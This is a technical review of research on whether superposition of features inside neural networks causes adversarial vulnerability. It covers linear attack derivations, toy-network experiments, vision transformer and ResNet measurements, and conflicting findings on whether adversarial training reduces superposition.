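Stevinson and colleagues extended the argument from reading features to choosing between classes. In their simplest setting, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. An encoder matrix Wₑ compresses the input x into activations h = Wₑx, which have fewer dimensions than there are classes. The network then scores each class c by taking the dot product of h and a class vector w_c, and picks the class with the highest score.

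Their first proposition gives the attack that most increases the score of a wrong class k relative to that of the right class j. A perturbation δ changes the activations by Wₑδ, so it changes the difference between the two scores by

$$(w_k-w_j)^\top W_e\,\delta = g^\top\delta,\qquad\text{where } g=W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$$

Among perturbations of length b, the one in the direction of g makes this product largest, and the gain is b times the length of g. The best attack therefore maps the difference between the two class vectors back to the input through the transpose of the encoder. If vᵢ is the encoder's direction for input i, the attack changes that input in proportion to vᵢ's overlap with w_k − w_j, even if the input is evidence for some third class. With more than two classes, the attack may not produce the answer k, because another class could score higher than both.

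The other proposition concerns transfer. Suppose that a second network is a rotated copy of the first, with encoder QWₑ and class vectors Qw_c, where Q is a rotation or reflection, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Then

$$(QW_e)^\top(Qw_k-Qw_j)=W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_k-w_j)=g$$

The rotation cancels out, so the same perturbation is the best attack on both networks, even if their weights are completely different and no two of their neurons respond alike.

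Shi and colleagues caution that the attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability, because the formula holds for any linear network of this kind, including one whose class vectors are all at right angles to each other. Finding out what superposition adds requires comparing networks with and without it.

Four classes in a plane are enough for such a comparison, with class 1 at (1, 0), class 2 at (0, 1), class 3 at (−1, 0) and class 4 at (0, −1). The encoder uses the same directions as the class vectors. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1). Its overlaps with the four directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1, so the attacker changes the four inputs in those proportions. Classes 3 and 4 are irrelevant to the choice between 1 and 2, yet the attack changes their inputs just as much. The vector of proportions has length 2, so the gain is 2b. With four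 dimensions, each class could have its own dimension, the proportions would be (−1, 1, 0, 0), and the gain would be only 1.41b.

The input (1, 0, 0, 0), which is pure evidence for class 1, has an adversarial example in the plane but not in four dimensions. In the plane, an attack of size 0.5 turns it into (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25), which gives classes 1 and 2 equal scores of 0.5. A slightly larger attack changes the network's answer to class 2, although there is still almost three times as much evidence for class 1. In four dimensions, a tie requires an attack of size 0.71, which turns the input into (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Anything larger makes class 2 the correct answer, so the network is not making a mistake when it chooses class 2.

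### Rival explanations

Adversarial examples can occur without superposition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed them to the way many small input changes add up. If a unit multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and sums the results, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. A CIFAR-10 photo consists of 3,072 numbers, so with weights of average size 0.1, changing each number by 0.01 moves the sum by about 3. They demonstrated the attack on a logistic regression model, which has no hidden layer in which features could overlap. The model's error rate in distinguishing handwritten 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% under the attack.

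The two explanations are compatible, and Stevinson and colleagues present theirs as a refinement of the other. Linearity lets small changes add up, and the arrangement of features determines which changes add up most. The explanations lead to different predictions when the number of inputs stays the same. The two four-class networks are both linear and have four inputs each, but the one with superposition is easier to attack.

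*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test of the linear explanation on trained networks. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and the strict form of the explanation assumes that a photo and its attacked version lie in the same region. The test found that they lay in different regions, and that the network was considerably less linear in the direction of a fast gradient sign attack than in a random direction. A network might still behave roughly linearly across many regions, but Stevinson and colleagues' propositions assume an exactly linear network, so the result is also a reason for caution about the superposition theory.

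Other theorists attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional space. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, designed a dataset in which every point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved results for classes of points on a single sphere. In high dimensions, almost every point on the sphere is a short step away from any set that is not too small. So if a class takes up enough of the space, nearly all its points lie close to the class boundary, whatever shape that boundary has. Rearranging the features inside a network could not remove this limit, whereas under the superposition theory, removing the overlaps should remove the attacks that depend on them. Both explanations can be right about different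 data, and a network can have both problems.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training first pulls the boundary between two classes very close to the data manifold, the thin surface on which realistic images lie. Training then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side. In this model, a short step off the surface is enough to cross the boundary. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly and then fluctuated without falling further. They also split PGD perturbations into a part that led off the surface and a part that ran along it. The part off the surface was almost enough to change the label by itself. The part along the surface barely affected the output, though it made changes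 that looked meaningful to a person, such as opening the loops of an 8 to make it more like a 2.

According to Stevinson and colleagues, an attack on overlapping features would usually also leave the surface on which natural images lie, because natural images do not activate features in the combinations the attack needs. The two theories could therefore describe the same perturbation, one in terms of images and the other in terms of activations. They differ on adversarial training. Shamir and colleagues hold that it mainly deepens the dimples in the decision boundary and otherwise changes the boundary little. If superposition is the main cause, adversarial training should change the representation, either by reducing the number of features or by arranging them less harmfully. Researchers can look for such changes inside a network. The proposition about rotated copies may also explain why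 attacks transfer between networks, which Shamir and colleagues left as their main open problem.

Some researchers instead blame low-rank weight matrices, whose outputs can vary in only a few independent directions. This agrees with the superposition theory that compression is risky, since a layer with more classes than dimensions always has low rank. But Stevinson and colleagues show that the rank does not determine the attack. For example, two networks of rank 2 can both have class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1), but have the third class at (0.71, 0.71) in the first network and (0.71, −0.71) in the second. In the first network, an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the third class's input unchanged, and the gain is 1.41b. In the second, the same attack changes the third class's input more than either of the other two, and the gain is 2b.

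According to the theory of non-robust features, fragility comes from the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it also depends on how the network represents that data. The same pattern could be robust in a network that encodes it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, but brittle in one where it overlaps with them. Two networks that learned the same patterns from the same data could therefore differ in vulnerability.

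In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects fragile features to superposition. Corrupting a fragile feature increases the network's loss, so a network trained on attacks may do better by not representing that feature at all. It then has fewer features to fit into the same space, and superposition decreases. Elimadi describes this argument as conceptual rather than a formal derivation, and tested it on small synthetic networks. If the argument is right, the data determine which features are fragile, and the loss from representing them depends on how crowded the network is.

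Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input. That weakness could be superposition when a network has little room for its features, and something else when it has plenty.

### How well superposition explains the six facts

Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. The table summarises how they explain the six facts on their list. Their explanation of transfer follows a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues.

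| Fact | Explanation by superposition |
|---|---|
| Essentially all networks have adversarial examples | An attacker can distort a feature through the features that overlap with it, and can do so again at each layer |
| Perturbations look like noise | The features under attack have nothing in common except their overlap with the target |
| Attacks often work on other networks | Networks trained on similar data may arrange their features similarly |
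| Adversarial training is expensive and lowers ordinary accuracy | Reducing superposition also reduces the network's capacity |
| Adversarially trained models are easier to interpret | With less superposition, a neuron can respond to a single feature and contains less noise |
| Networks can learn from mislabelled attacked images | The attacks contain combinations of circuits that are useful on ordinary images |

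The explanation of why adversarial examples exist is the best supported. For a single linear layer, it follows from the interference formula. Gorton and Lewis's claim that errors build up from layer to layer is reasonable, but they argue for it only in words. The logistic regression example also shows that the explanation cannot cover every model.

The explanation of why attacks transfer between networks is only half proved. Networks with the same arrangement of features share the same best attacks, but nobody has proved that separately trained networks will arrive at the same arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found a reason to expect some similarity. Their toy models tended to put features that occur together at right angles, and features that never occur together in opposite directions, so the data partly determine the arrangement. Where the data don't determine it, each network could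 arrive at a different arrangement, and attacks would rarely transfer. This might also explain the attacks that Nakkiran built to fool only one network, although nobody has derived them from superposition.

The loss of accuracy follows partly from the lower bound on overlaps. In a layer with 20 dimensions, an average squared gain of 2b² or less is possible only with 40 features or fewer, so a network that started with 100 would have to give up at least 60. How much accuracy it loses depends on what those features were for. This explanation also depends on the assumption that adversarial training reduces superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest thinking of ordinary training as keeping the average interference low and of adversarial training as keeping the worst interference low, but they say this is not a formal derivation. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, partly for the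 simpler reason that every batch of images requires a new search for attacks.

The other three explanations are plausible, but they have not been derived from the theory. In the four-class example, the best attack changes unrelated inputs. In a photo, however, the unrelated features might be fur or wheels, and the theory does not show that a faint mixture of them would look like noise. Shamir and colleagues argue more directly that there is no reason to expect a step at right angles to the direction of the target class to resemble that class, and that in a space with very many dimensions such a step typically consists of tiny changes to all the pixels.

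Less superposition also does not guarantee neurons that are easier to interpret, since neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, the feature directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are at right angles, but both neurons respond to both features.

The explanation of learning from mislabelled images is the least developed. In the four-class example, an attack towards class 2 adds some real evidence for class 2, but the attacked input still contains more evidence for class 1. The algebra doesn't explain why a new network should learn from the weaker evidence. Shamir and colleagues explain the same experiment geometrically. The attacks push the training images off the data manifold, in a direction that depends on the class. A new network that fits the shifted images with their wrong labels learns nearly the same boundary as the original network, so it classifies ordinary images correctly.

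## Experiments on small synthetic networks

Researchers invent the features for a toy network and generate its data from them, so they can measure superposition exactly, raise or lower it, and attack the network to see whether it has become harder to fool. They can't do this with a large image classifier, because nobody has a complete list of the features it represents. However, a toy network may have only the weaknesses its designers built in, and some of its results may follow from the design alone.

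### A network that rebuilds its input

Gorton and Lewis used a simplified version of the toy network that Elhage and colleagues had introduced. The input x is a list of 100 numbers, one for each feature. A matrix W compresses them into 20 hidden units h, and the same matrix, transposed, expands them into a reconstruction x′:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

Here b is a learned constant for each feature, which lets the network subtract small false signals. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity. When every feature is present in every input, the network does best without superposition. As features become rarer, it represents more of them.

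Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it ignores it. The sum of all the squared entries of W, written ‖W‖²_F, is therefore roughly the number of represented features, and dividing by the number of hidden units gives the features per dimension:

$$\frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{20}$$

A value of 1 means the network represents about 20 features in its 20 dimensions, and a network that represents all 100 features scores about 5. Gorton and Lewis give the number of features as the divisor, but a count per dimension requires dividing by the 20 hidden units. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that multiplying the weights by a constant changes this measure arbitrarily. This matters less here because the network uses the same W to compress and reconstruct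 its input, so rescaling W would spoil the reconstruction.

### More superposition, more damage

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks on data ranging from inputs that each contained every feature to inputs where each feature appeared only a tenth of the time. The task has no class labels, so they measured an attack's success by how much it worsened the reconstruction. Like Elhage and colleagues, they limited the attack's size to a tenth of the average input's length. They compared the damage with that done to the network trained on the densest data, which has no superposition.

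Gorton and Lewis tried two kinds of attack. The first was the one Elhage and colleagues had calculated from the weights. Under this attack, vulnerability rose almost in a straight line with features per dimension, at a correlation of about 0.99. But it targets a single output and may do less damage to the reconstruction as a whole, so for their main results they used a second attack, which added a little noise to the input and took a single step along the gradient. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions.

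They do not explain the dip, and the interference formula does not predict it. Two opposite features overlap by −1, so the square of the attacker's gain is 1 + 1 = 2 times the squared size of the attack, as expected for two features per dimension. The dip probably comes from something the formula leaves out, possibly the ReLU. In an opposite pair, whatever raises one reading lowers the other, and the ReLU turns a negative reading into zero, so part of the damage never reaches the output. The number of features per dimension therefore does not fully determine how vulnerable a network is.

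Gorton and Lewis varied superposition indirectly, by changing the sparsity of the data. This also changed the inputs under attack, so superposition may not be the only cause of the effect they measured. They argue that this should make them underestimate the effect of superposition, because when fewer features are active, fewer ReLUs are open for an attack to pass through. That is plausible, but changing superposition while keeping the data fixed would be a better test.

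Adversarial training comes close to doing this. Gorton and Lewis trained new networks at the same sparsity levels, weighting the loss on clean and attacked inputs equally. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable to attack than ordinary ones. In one pair they examined closely, features in the ordinary network interfered with each other about twice as much on average as those in the robust one. Attacking the ordinary network activated many interfering features that the clean input had not, while in the robust network clean and attacked inputs activated similarly small numbers of them. The arrangement of the remaining features looked very similar in robust and ordinary networks.

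In this model, making a network robust reduces its superposition. It is less certain that lower superposition made the network robust, since adversarial training can change other things too. In fact, the robust networks were often harder to attack than their features per dimension would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable to attack than others with the same number of features, which would also fit the dip.

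### Attacks that match the prediction

A worse reconstruction is not quite an adversarial example, because reconstruction has no correct answer for the attack to leave unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues therefore trained the linear classifier from their theory, in which the correct class is the one with the most total evidence in the input. They could add up the evidence again after any attack, and they counted the attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct class stayed the same.

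The networks had fewer dimensions than classes but still reached over 95% accuracy on unaltered inputs. Stevinson and colleagues attacked them with PGD and compared each successful perturbation with the one their theory predicts. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two perturbations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with 0.00 for random perturbations.

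These figures are less impressive than they look, because much of the agreement is built in. PGD follows the gradient of the loss. For this linear network, with j as the right class and p_c as the probability that the network gives to class c, that gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{c\neq j}p_c\,W_e^\top(w_c-w_j)$$

Each term is the theory's predicted attack towards one wrong class, weighted by the probability the network assigns to that class. If one wrong class has most of the probability, the gradient is almost exactly the predicted attack. A similarity near 1 therefore mainly confirms that PGD climbs the gradient. It would be just as high in a network without superposition, because the formula doesn't require the class vectors to overlap.

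*Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*, from Second Look Research, a group that replicates published work, repeated the toy experiments and found the same result. Its attacks ran to the end instead of stopping at the first wrong answer, and the similarity rounded to 1.00 at all three network sizes. In networks with as many dimensions as classes, the attacks still pointed in the predicted direction but failed. The group also used a fairer random baseline, keeping only random perturbations that fooled the network. These had a similarity of 0.64 in the smallest network and 0.21 in the largest, so some of the agreement comes from selecting attacks that work.

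Adding a ReLU to the output hardly changed Stevinson and colleagues' figures, but PGD could still follow a gradient. Attacks that do not use the network's gradient are a harder test. For 90 classes, an attack that estimates the gradient from small trial changes reached 0.79, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, reached 0.55. The Square Attack result is the most informative, because a search that used no information about the geometry still ended up roughly halfway to the predicted attack. This suggests that the network is weakest in the predicted direction.

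### Removing the bottleneck

Isolating the effect of superposition requires comparing networks with and without it. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned to put the class vectors at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size they tried.

Part of this result, too, follows from the design. Once every class has its own dimension and the network weights all the evidence equally, an attack can change the answer only by changing which class has the most evidence, as in the earlier four-class example, and that doesn't count as a success. The experiment adds that ordinary training finds this solution when there is room for it. The more informative comparison is among networks that have too little room. Stevinson and colleagues measured how many inputs the networks still classified correctly after an attack of size 0.2:

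| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy falls steadily along each row. The number of classes also rises along each row, which could make the task harder for reasons unrelated to superposition. But the number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because the network with ten classes in five dimensions got 87.2% right under attack, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions got only 11.1%. The ratio of classes to dimensions is not the whole explanation either, because with two or more classes per dimension, the wider network was always more robust at the same ratio.

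The exact percentages are not very reliable. Second Look Research trained its networks four times as long and started its attacks from random points, a step the paper describes but the released code lacked. Robust accuracy was then 50.4% instead of 31.0% for three classes per dimension in the narrow network, and 70.5% instead of 87.2% for two classes per dimension in the wide one. At both widths, however, it again fell with every increase in classes per dimension.

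Stevinson and colleagues also kept one class vector at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not perturb that class's inputs. The attack formula predicts exactly this result, so it is more a check on the algebra than a discovery.

### Why some attacks transfer

The theory explains transfer only if separately trained networks arrange their features similarly. Whether they do depends on training, so algebra alone cannot show it.

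Stevinson and colleagues varied how the inputs occur together. In the first condition, all inputs were independent. In the second, classes came in pairs whose inputs were active at the same time. In the third, they placed the classes around a circle and drew a random point on it for each example, so that classes near the point were more likely to be active. They trained ten networks per condition from different random starting weights. For each of the 45 pairs of networks within a condition, they compared the two arrangements and tried the attacks made for one network on the other.

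With independent inputs, the attacks transferred 5% of the time. Pairing the classes raised this to 33%, and the circle raised it to 98%. The arrangements became more alike in the same order. For six classes in two dimensions, the correlation between two networks' arrangements was 0.18 for independent inputs, 0.47 for pairs and 0.92 for the circle.

This is the strongest of the synthetic results, since the outcome could easily have been different. It suggests that attacks on real classifiers might transfer, even between networks with different weights, because the data may largely determine which features end up close together. Whether photos constrain features this much is a separate question. Even in the toy setting, pairing constrained the larger networks very little, raising the correlation only from 0.17 to 0.25 with 90 classes.

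The reason for the similarity is less settled. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that training moves features apart if they often occur together, so that they interfere less. Second Look Research found the same trend in transfer, but in its networks this separation happened only when the bottleneck was wide enough. In narrow bottlenecks, paired classes moved towards each other until they shared a direction.

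### Which features adversarial training drops

If adversarial training reduces superposition, the network must lose something, and Elimadi proposed that it loses the non-robust features. Elimadi tested this on the same network with 100 features and 20 hidden units. A feature counted as lost if its direction in W was shorter than 0.01.

In the first experiment, where all features were alike, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at sparsities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. Elimadi chose this range because the difference appears there consistently. The effect does not hold in general, since both kinds of network drop most features below about 0.7 and keep them all from about 0.98.

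Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with the rest, while the kept ones tended to form opposite pairs, the arrangement at which Gorton and Lewis saw their dip. The finding about dropped features is shaky because the comparison rescales every vector to the same length, and the direction of a vector shorter than 0.01 may be little more than a leftover from training.

Elimadi built a second dataset to test whether a network preferentially drops fragile features, because this can't be tested when all features are identical. In this dataset, 30 randomly chosen features were multiplied by 6.0 and labelled robust, and the other 70 were multiplied by 0.2 and labelled non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsities. The ordinary network dropped none of them at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

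The published code can be used to check whether the network could have produced anything other than a perfect match. The code draws each feature value between 0 and 1 and sets it to zero unless it exceeds the sparsity, so at a sparsity of 0.9 every active value lies between 0.9 and 1. After scaling, an active robust feature has a size of about 5.7 and an active non-robust one about 0.19. On average three robust features are active at once, so a typical input has a length between 9 and 10. The attacker may change the input by up to 10% of the average length, or just under 1.

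An attack of length 1 is about five times the size of a non-robust feature. On average, seven non-robust features are active, with a combined length of about 0.5, so the attacker can erase them all and still have most of the budget left, or create a false one at several times its natural size. A robust feature is about six times the size of the attack. The network can therefore subtract a constant large enough to remove a false signal of 1 and still detect a real one of 5.7, but any such constant would also remove a real signal of 0.19. Ignoring all 70 non-robust features adds only about 0.23 to the network's squared error per input, while an attack of length 1 can add about 1 through a single feature that the network reproduces faithfully.

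The design therefore largely forces the result. Agreement across sparsities adds little evidence, because at a sparsity of 0.78 the attack is even larger, about 1.4, and the non-robust features are slightly smaller. The experiment does show that adversarial training made the network drop features, because ordinary training on the same data kept all 100 at the two highest sparsities.

A more demanding version would give the features a range of sizes around the attack budget and find the size at which the network starts to treat them differently. Elimadi notes that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio between the two sizes. Restoring labels would also help, because Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature as one whose link with the label an attacker can reverse. Elimadi's non-robust features are only faint and have no label to predict, which Elimadi acknowledges by calling them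 an approximation.

### From toy networks to real ones

Together, the experiments make a good case that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues' networks failed under attack only when features had to share dimensions, but their robustness without superposition depends heavily on the task. The evidence for each class is a plain sum, there are no wrong labels to memorise, and the network is linear, so once superposition was gone there was nothing else to attack. Nakkiran's network, trained on noisy black and white images, became fragile by fitting wrong labels. These toy tasks exclude that possibility, so they cannot show that superposition is necessary for vulnerability.

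Experiments on toy networks also cannot show how much of a real classifier's vulnerability is due to superposition. Gorton and Lewis concede that they could not measure its share without a way to change superposition in real networks. Stevinson and colleagues argue that networks commonly have fewer dimensions than features to represent. The image classifier ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096. Larger models have more dimensions, but they probably also have more to represent. Superposition is therefore likely in large networks, but this does not show that it is the weakness attackers usually find. Bereska and colleagues also found evidence against one prediction from the toy networks: adversarial training sometimes increases the number of features in small trained image classifiers.

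## Measurements inside trained image classifiers

Shi and colleagues point out that researchers must propose which input properties a trained image classifier represents, and then estimate a direction for each, before they can apply the definition of superposition to it. Studies of real classifiers therefore use proxies that should rise and fall with superposition. Gorton and Lewis use the error of a sparse autoencoder, Stevinson and colleagues use the overlap between classes in the last layer, and Bereska and colleagues use the number of autoencoder features that share a layer's activity. Two of these proxies have led to opposite conclusions about adversarial training.

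### How well an autoencoder reconstructs a robust network

Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 classifiers that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet, one normally and the others against attacks of ℓ2 size 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each of the ResNet-18's four stages. Because activations differed in size and spread between networks, they standardised each network's activations separately. For the main comparison, they used autoencoders that keep a fixed number of entries active (8, 16 or 32). At each setting, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks with less error.

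Gorton and Lewis take the lower autoencoder error on robust networks as a sign that these networks have less superposition. With more superposition, an autoencoder has more features to cover, more of them are active on any image, and it more often mistakes one for another. Gorton and Lewis could not think of any other change in a network that would lower the error.

An autoencoder may have lower error on a robust network than on an ordinary one even if neither network has any superposition. Suppose that a layer in each network has 100 neurons and each neuron represents a single feature. If a typical photo activates 40 features in the ordinary network but only 20 in the robust one, an autoencoder limited to 16 entries must leave out 24 features in the ordinary network and 4 in the robust one, so the error will probably be lower for the robust network. Adversarial training could plausibly reduce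 the number of active features in this way, since a network that ignores faint patterns has less to represent in each photo. Shi and colleagues also object that alternative explanations for the lower error remain untested.

Gorton and Lewis's other experiment looked at the attacks themselves. If an attack works by activating many overlapping features, an attacked photo should activate more entries in the dictionary. They counted the active entries for 100,000 images in each condition:

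| Part of the network | Unaltered images | Fast gradient sign method | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

PGD nearly tripled the feature count in the last stage, while the single-step attack raised it by only 2%. Gorton and Lewis interpret the PGD result as false signals building up from stage to stage, which a many-step attack can exploit better. They do not report how often either attack changed the label. If the single-step attack often did, a network can fail without a large increase in features in its last stage.

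The surge under PGD may also occur because the activations are unusual, whatever made them so. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photos learns to represent ordinary activations with few entries. PGD can produce activations unlike those of any photo, and the autoencoder may need many entries to represent them. Moving the activations as far as PGD does, but in random directions, and counting the entries again would help to tell these explanations apart.

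### Side effects of attacks in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues studied the class vectors, which they could read directly from the weights of the last layer, so they did not have to estimate features. Their main network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and inserted a layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the output. The ten-dimensional layer has room for each of the ten classes to have its own dimension.

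In one of their examples, an attack that made the network call a truck a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". According to the superposition theory, such side effects follow from the overlaps between class vectors. For an attack δ from class s to class t, Stevinson and colleagues calculated two numbers for every other class c:

$$r_c=w_c^\top(w_t-w_s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_c=(\nabla_x z_c)^\top\delta$$

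Here z_c is the score of class c. The prediction r_c depends only on the weights, while a_c estimates how much the attack pushes the score of c up or down. They then calculated the correlation between the two across classes, leaving out s and t because any successful attack changes their scores in a known direction. The table gives the results for attacks of up to 2/255 per pixel:

| Dimensions before the output | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
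|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell as the bottleneck widened on three other image datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100 dimensions. ResNet-50 networks were at least 94.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 at every width, and their correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33, so the poor accuracy of the narrowest transformers does not explain the trend.

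As in the toy experiments, part of the agreement follows from how the two numbers are defined. By the chain rule, a_c is the dot product of w_c with u, the gradient-based prediction of how the attack moves the narrow layer's activations. The other number compares w_c with w_t − w_s, so the two agree to the extent that u points in that direction.

In two dimensions, if the class vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, the correlation is roughly the cosine of the angle between u and w_t − w_s. A successful attack has to raise the score of t relative to s, which keeps this angle below 90°. Angles chosen at random within that limit would give an average correlation of about 0.64, which is a fairer baseline than zero. The observed 0.89 is clearly higher, which suggests that attacks cross the boundary between the two classes fairly directly. With ten dimensions, the class vectors are nearly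 at right angles, so r_c is close to zero for every class and there is little left to predict.

The last column of the table matters more for explaining what makes classifiers vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues use it to argue that attacks don't succeed merely because a narrow network is weaker. When they narrowed the layer from ten dimensions to two, accuracy on images with ordinary noise, blur and weather effects fell from 77.2% to 50.2%. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, but accuracy under attack hardly changed.

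But the same column is evidence against superposition among the classes being the main weakness. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap to a fifth and gave every class its own dimension. This raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points, whereas in the toy networks, giving every class its own dimension removed nearly all the vulnerability. As a share of accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under attack fell from about 20% to about 15%. The overlaps in the last layer thus help to predict what else an attack changes, but seem to have little influence on whether it succeeds. Earlier layers probably contain a weakness that is easier to exploit, which might be superposition among other features or something else.

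Stevinson and colleagues also found that a network can crowd its classes together without a bottleneck. They increased *weight decay*, a common training technique that penalises large weights, in a transformer with 384 dimensions before the output. The number of independent directions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that standard regularisation may inadvertently create vulnerabilities. This remains a conjecture, because the correlation describes which scores an attack changes, not how small an attack can be. Measuring robust accuracy at each level of weight decay would test it.

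The transformer results also provide some support for the theory of transfer. Networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their classes similarly, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. When Stevinson and colleagues instead started from a transformer already trained on about 14 million images, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its classes were about equally far apart, and their order varied between runs. They suggest that the shared arrangement reflects which classes are hard for a network to tell apart, and that it disappears when none are. If attacks transfer because networks share an arrangement, they should transfer less well between these pretrained networks.

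### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues wanted a number that could be compared across networks. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer with N neurons, run it on many images, and add up how strongly each dictionary entry was active. If entry i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activation, the number of *effective features* F and the features per neuron ψ are

$$F=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right),\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}$$

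The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly the activation is spread. F equals the number of active entries when their shares are all equal, and is close to 1 when one entry has nearly all the activation.

If a layer has two neurons and its autoencoder uses four entries, each with a share of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, so there are four effective features, or two per neuron. If the shares are instead 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, which gives 2.56 effective features, or 1.28 per neuron, because the three weaker entries count for less. Bereska and colleagues use the term superposition when there is more than one effective feature per neuron.

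They tested the method on 100 toy networks with known features. Estimates from the autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. Since the count also depends on the autoencoder's settings, they recommend using it to compare networks rather than treating it as a literal number of features.

The measure ignores the angles between features. Both versions of the two-neuron example could have the same four directions. The interference formula would then give the same maximum gain for an attacker, even though the effective features differ by more than half. A rise in F therefore does not necessarily mean that a network has become easier to attack.

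Bereska and colleagues used the measure to test the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They trained networks of different sizes on handwritten digits, photos of clothing and CIFAR-10, using two to ten classes. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features on two-class tasks, to at most about double, but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks, especially in early layers. The effect shifted further towards a reduction on the clothing photos, which are harder to classify than the digits.

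The effect of adversarial training also depended on network size. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues call these two regimes *scarcity* and *abundance*. In their interpretation, a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without enough capacity has to drop some. Some results do not fit this interpretation. With three classes, mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them, and some two-class networks had fewer features than comparable three-class ones.

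In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the number of effective features in early layers by up to 50%, left the middle layers about the same, and raised the number in the last two stages by up to four times. In a version a quarter as wide, the number no longer rose in the late stages and fell less in the early layers. Bereska and colleagues suggest that early layers process fine detail that tiny perturbations can easily corrupt, whereas later layers represent more meaningful properties and can safely add features.

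### Possible reasons for the conflict

Gorton and Lewis concluded that adversarial training reduces superposition in a ResNet-18. Bereska and colleagues trained the same architecture on other data and found that adversarial training can increase superposition while making the network more robust. If Bereska and colleagues are right, fewer features cannot be the general reason why networks are robust, or why people find robust networks easier to interpret.

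The number of classes could reconcile the results. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions in its last stage, which is few for ImageNet's 1,000 classes but plenty for CIFAR-10's ten. Under the rule Bereska and colleagues propose, the ImageNet network should lack room and lose features, as Gorton and Lewis infer, while the CIFAR-10 network can add some. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. Gorton and Lewis did not count effective features, and Bereska and colleagues did not use ImageNet. The studies also used different images and attacks.

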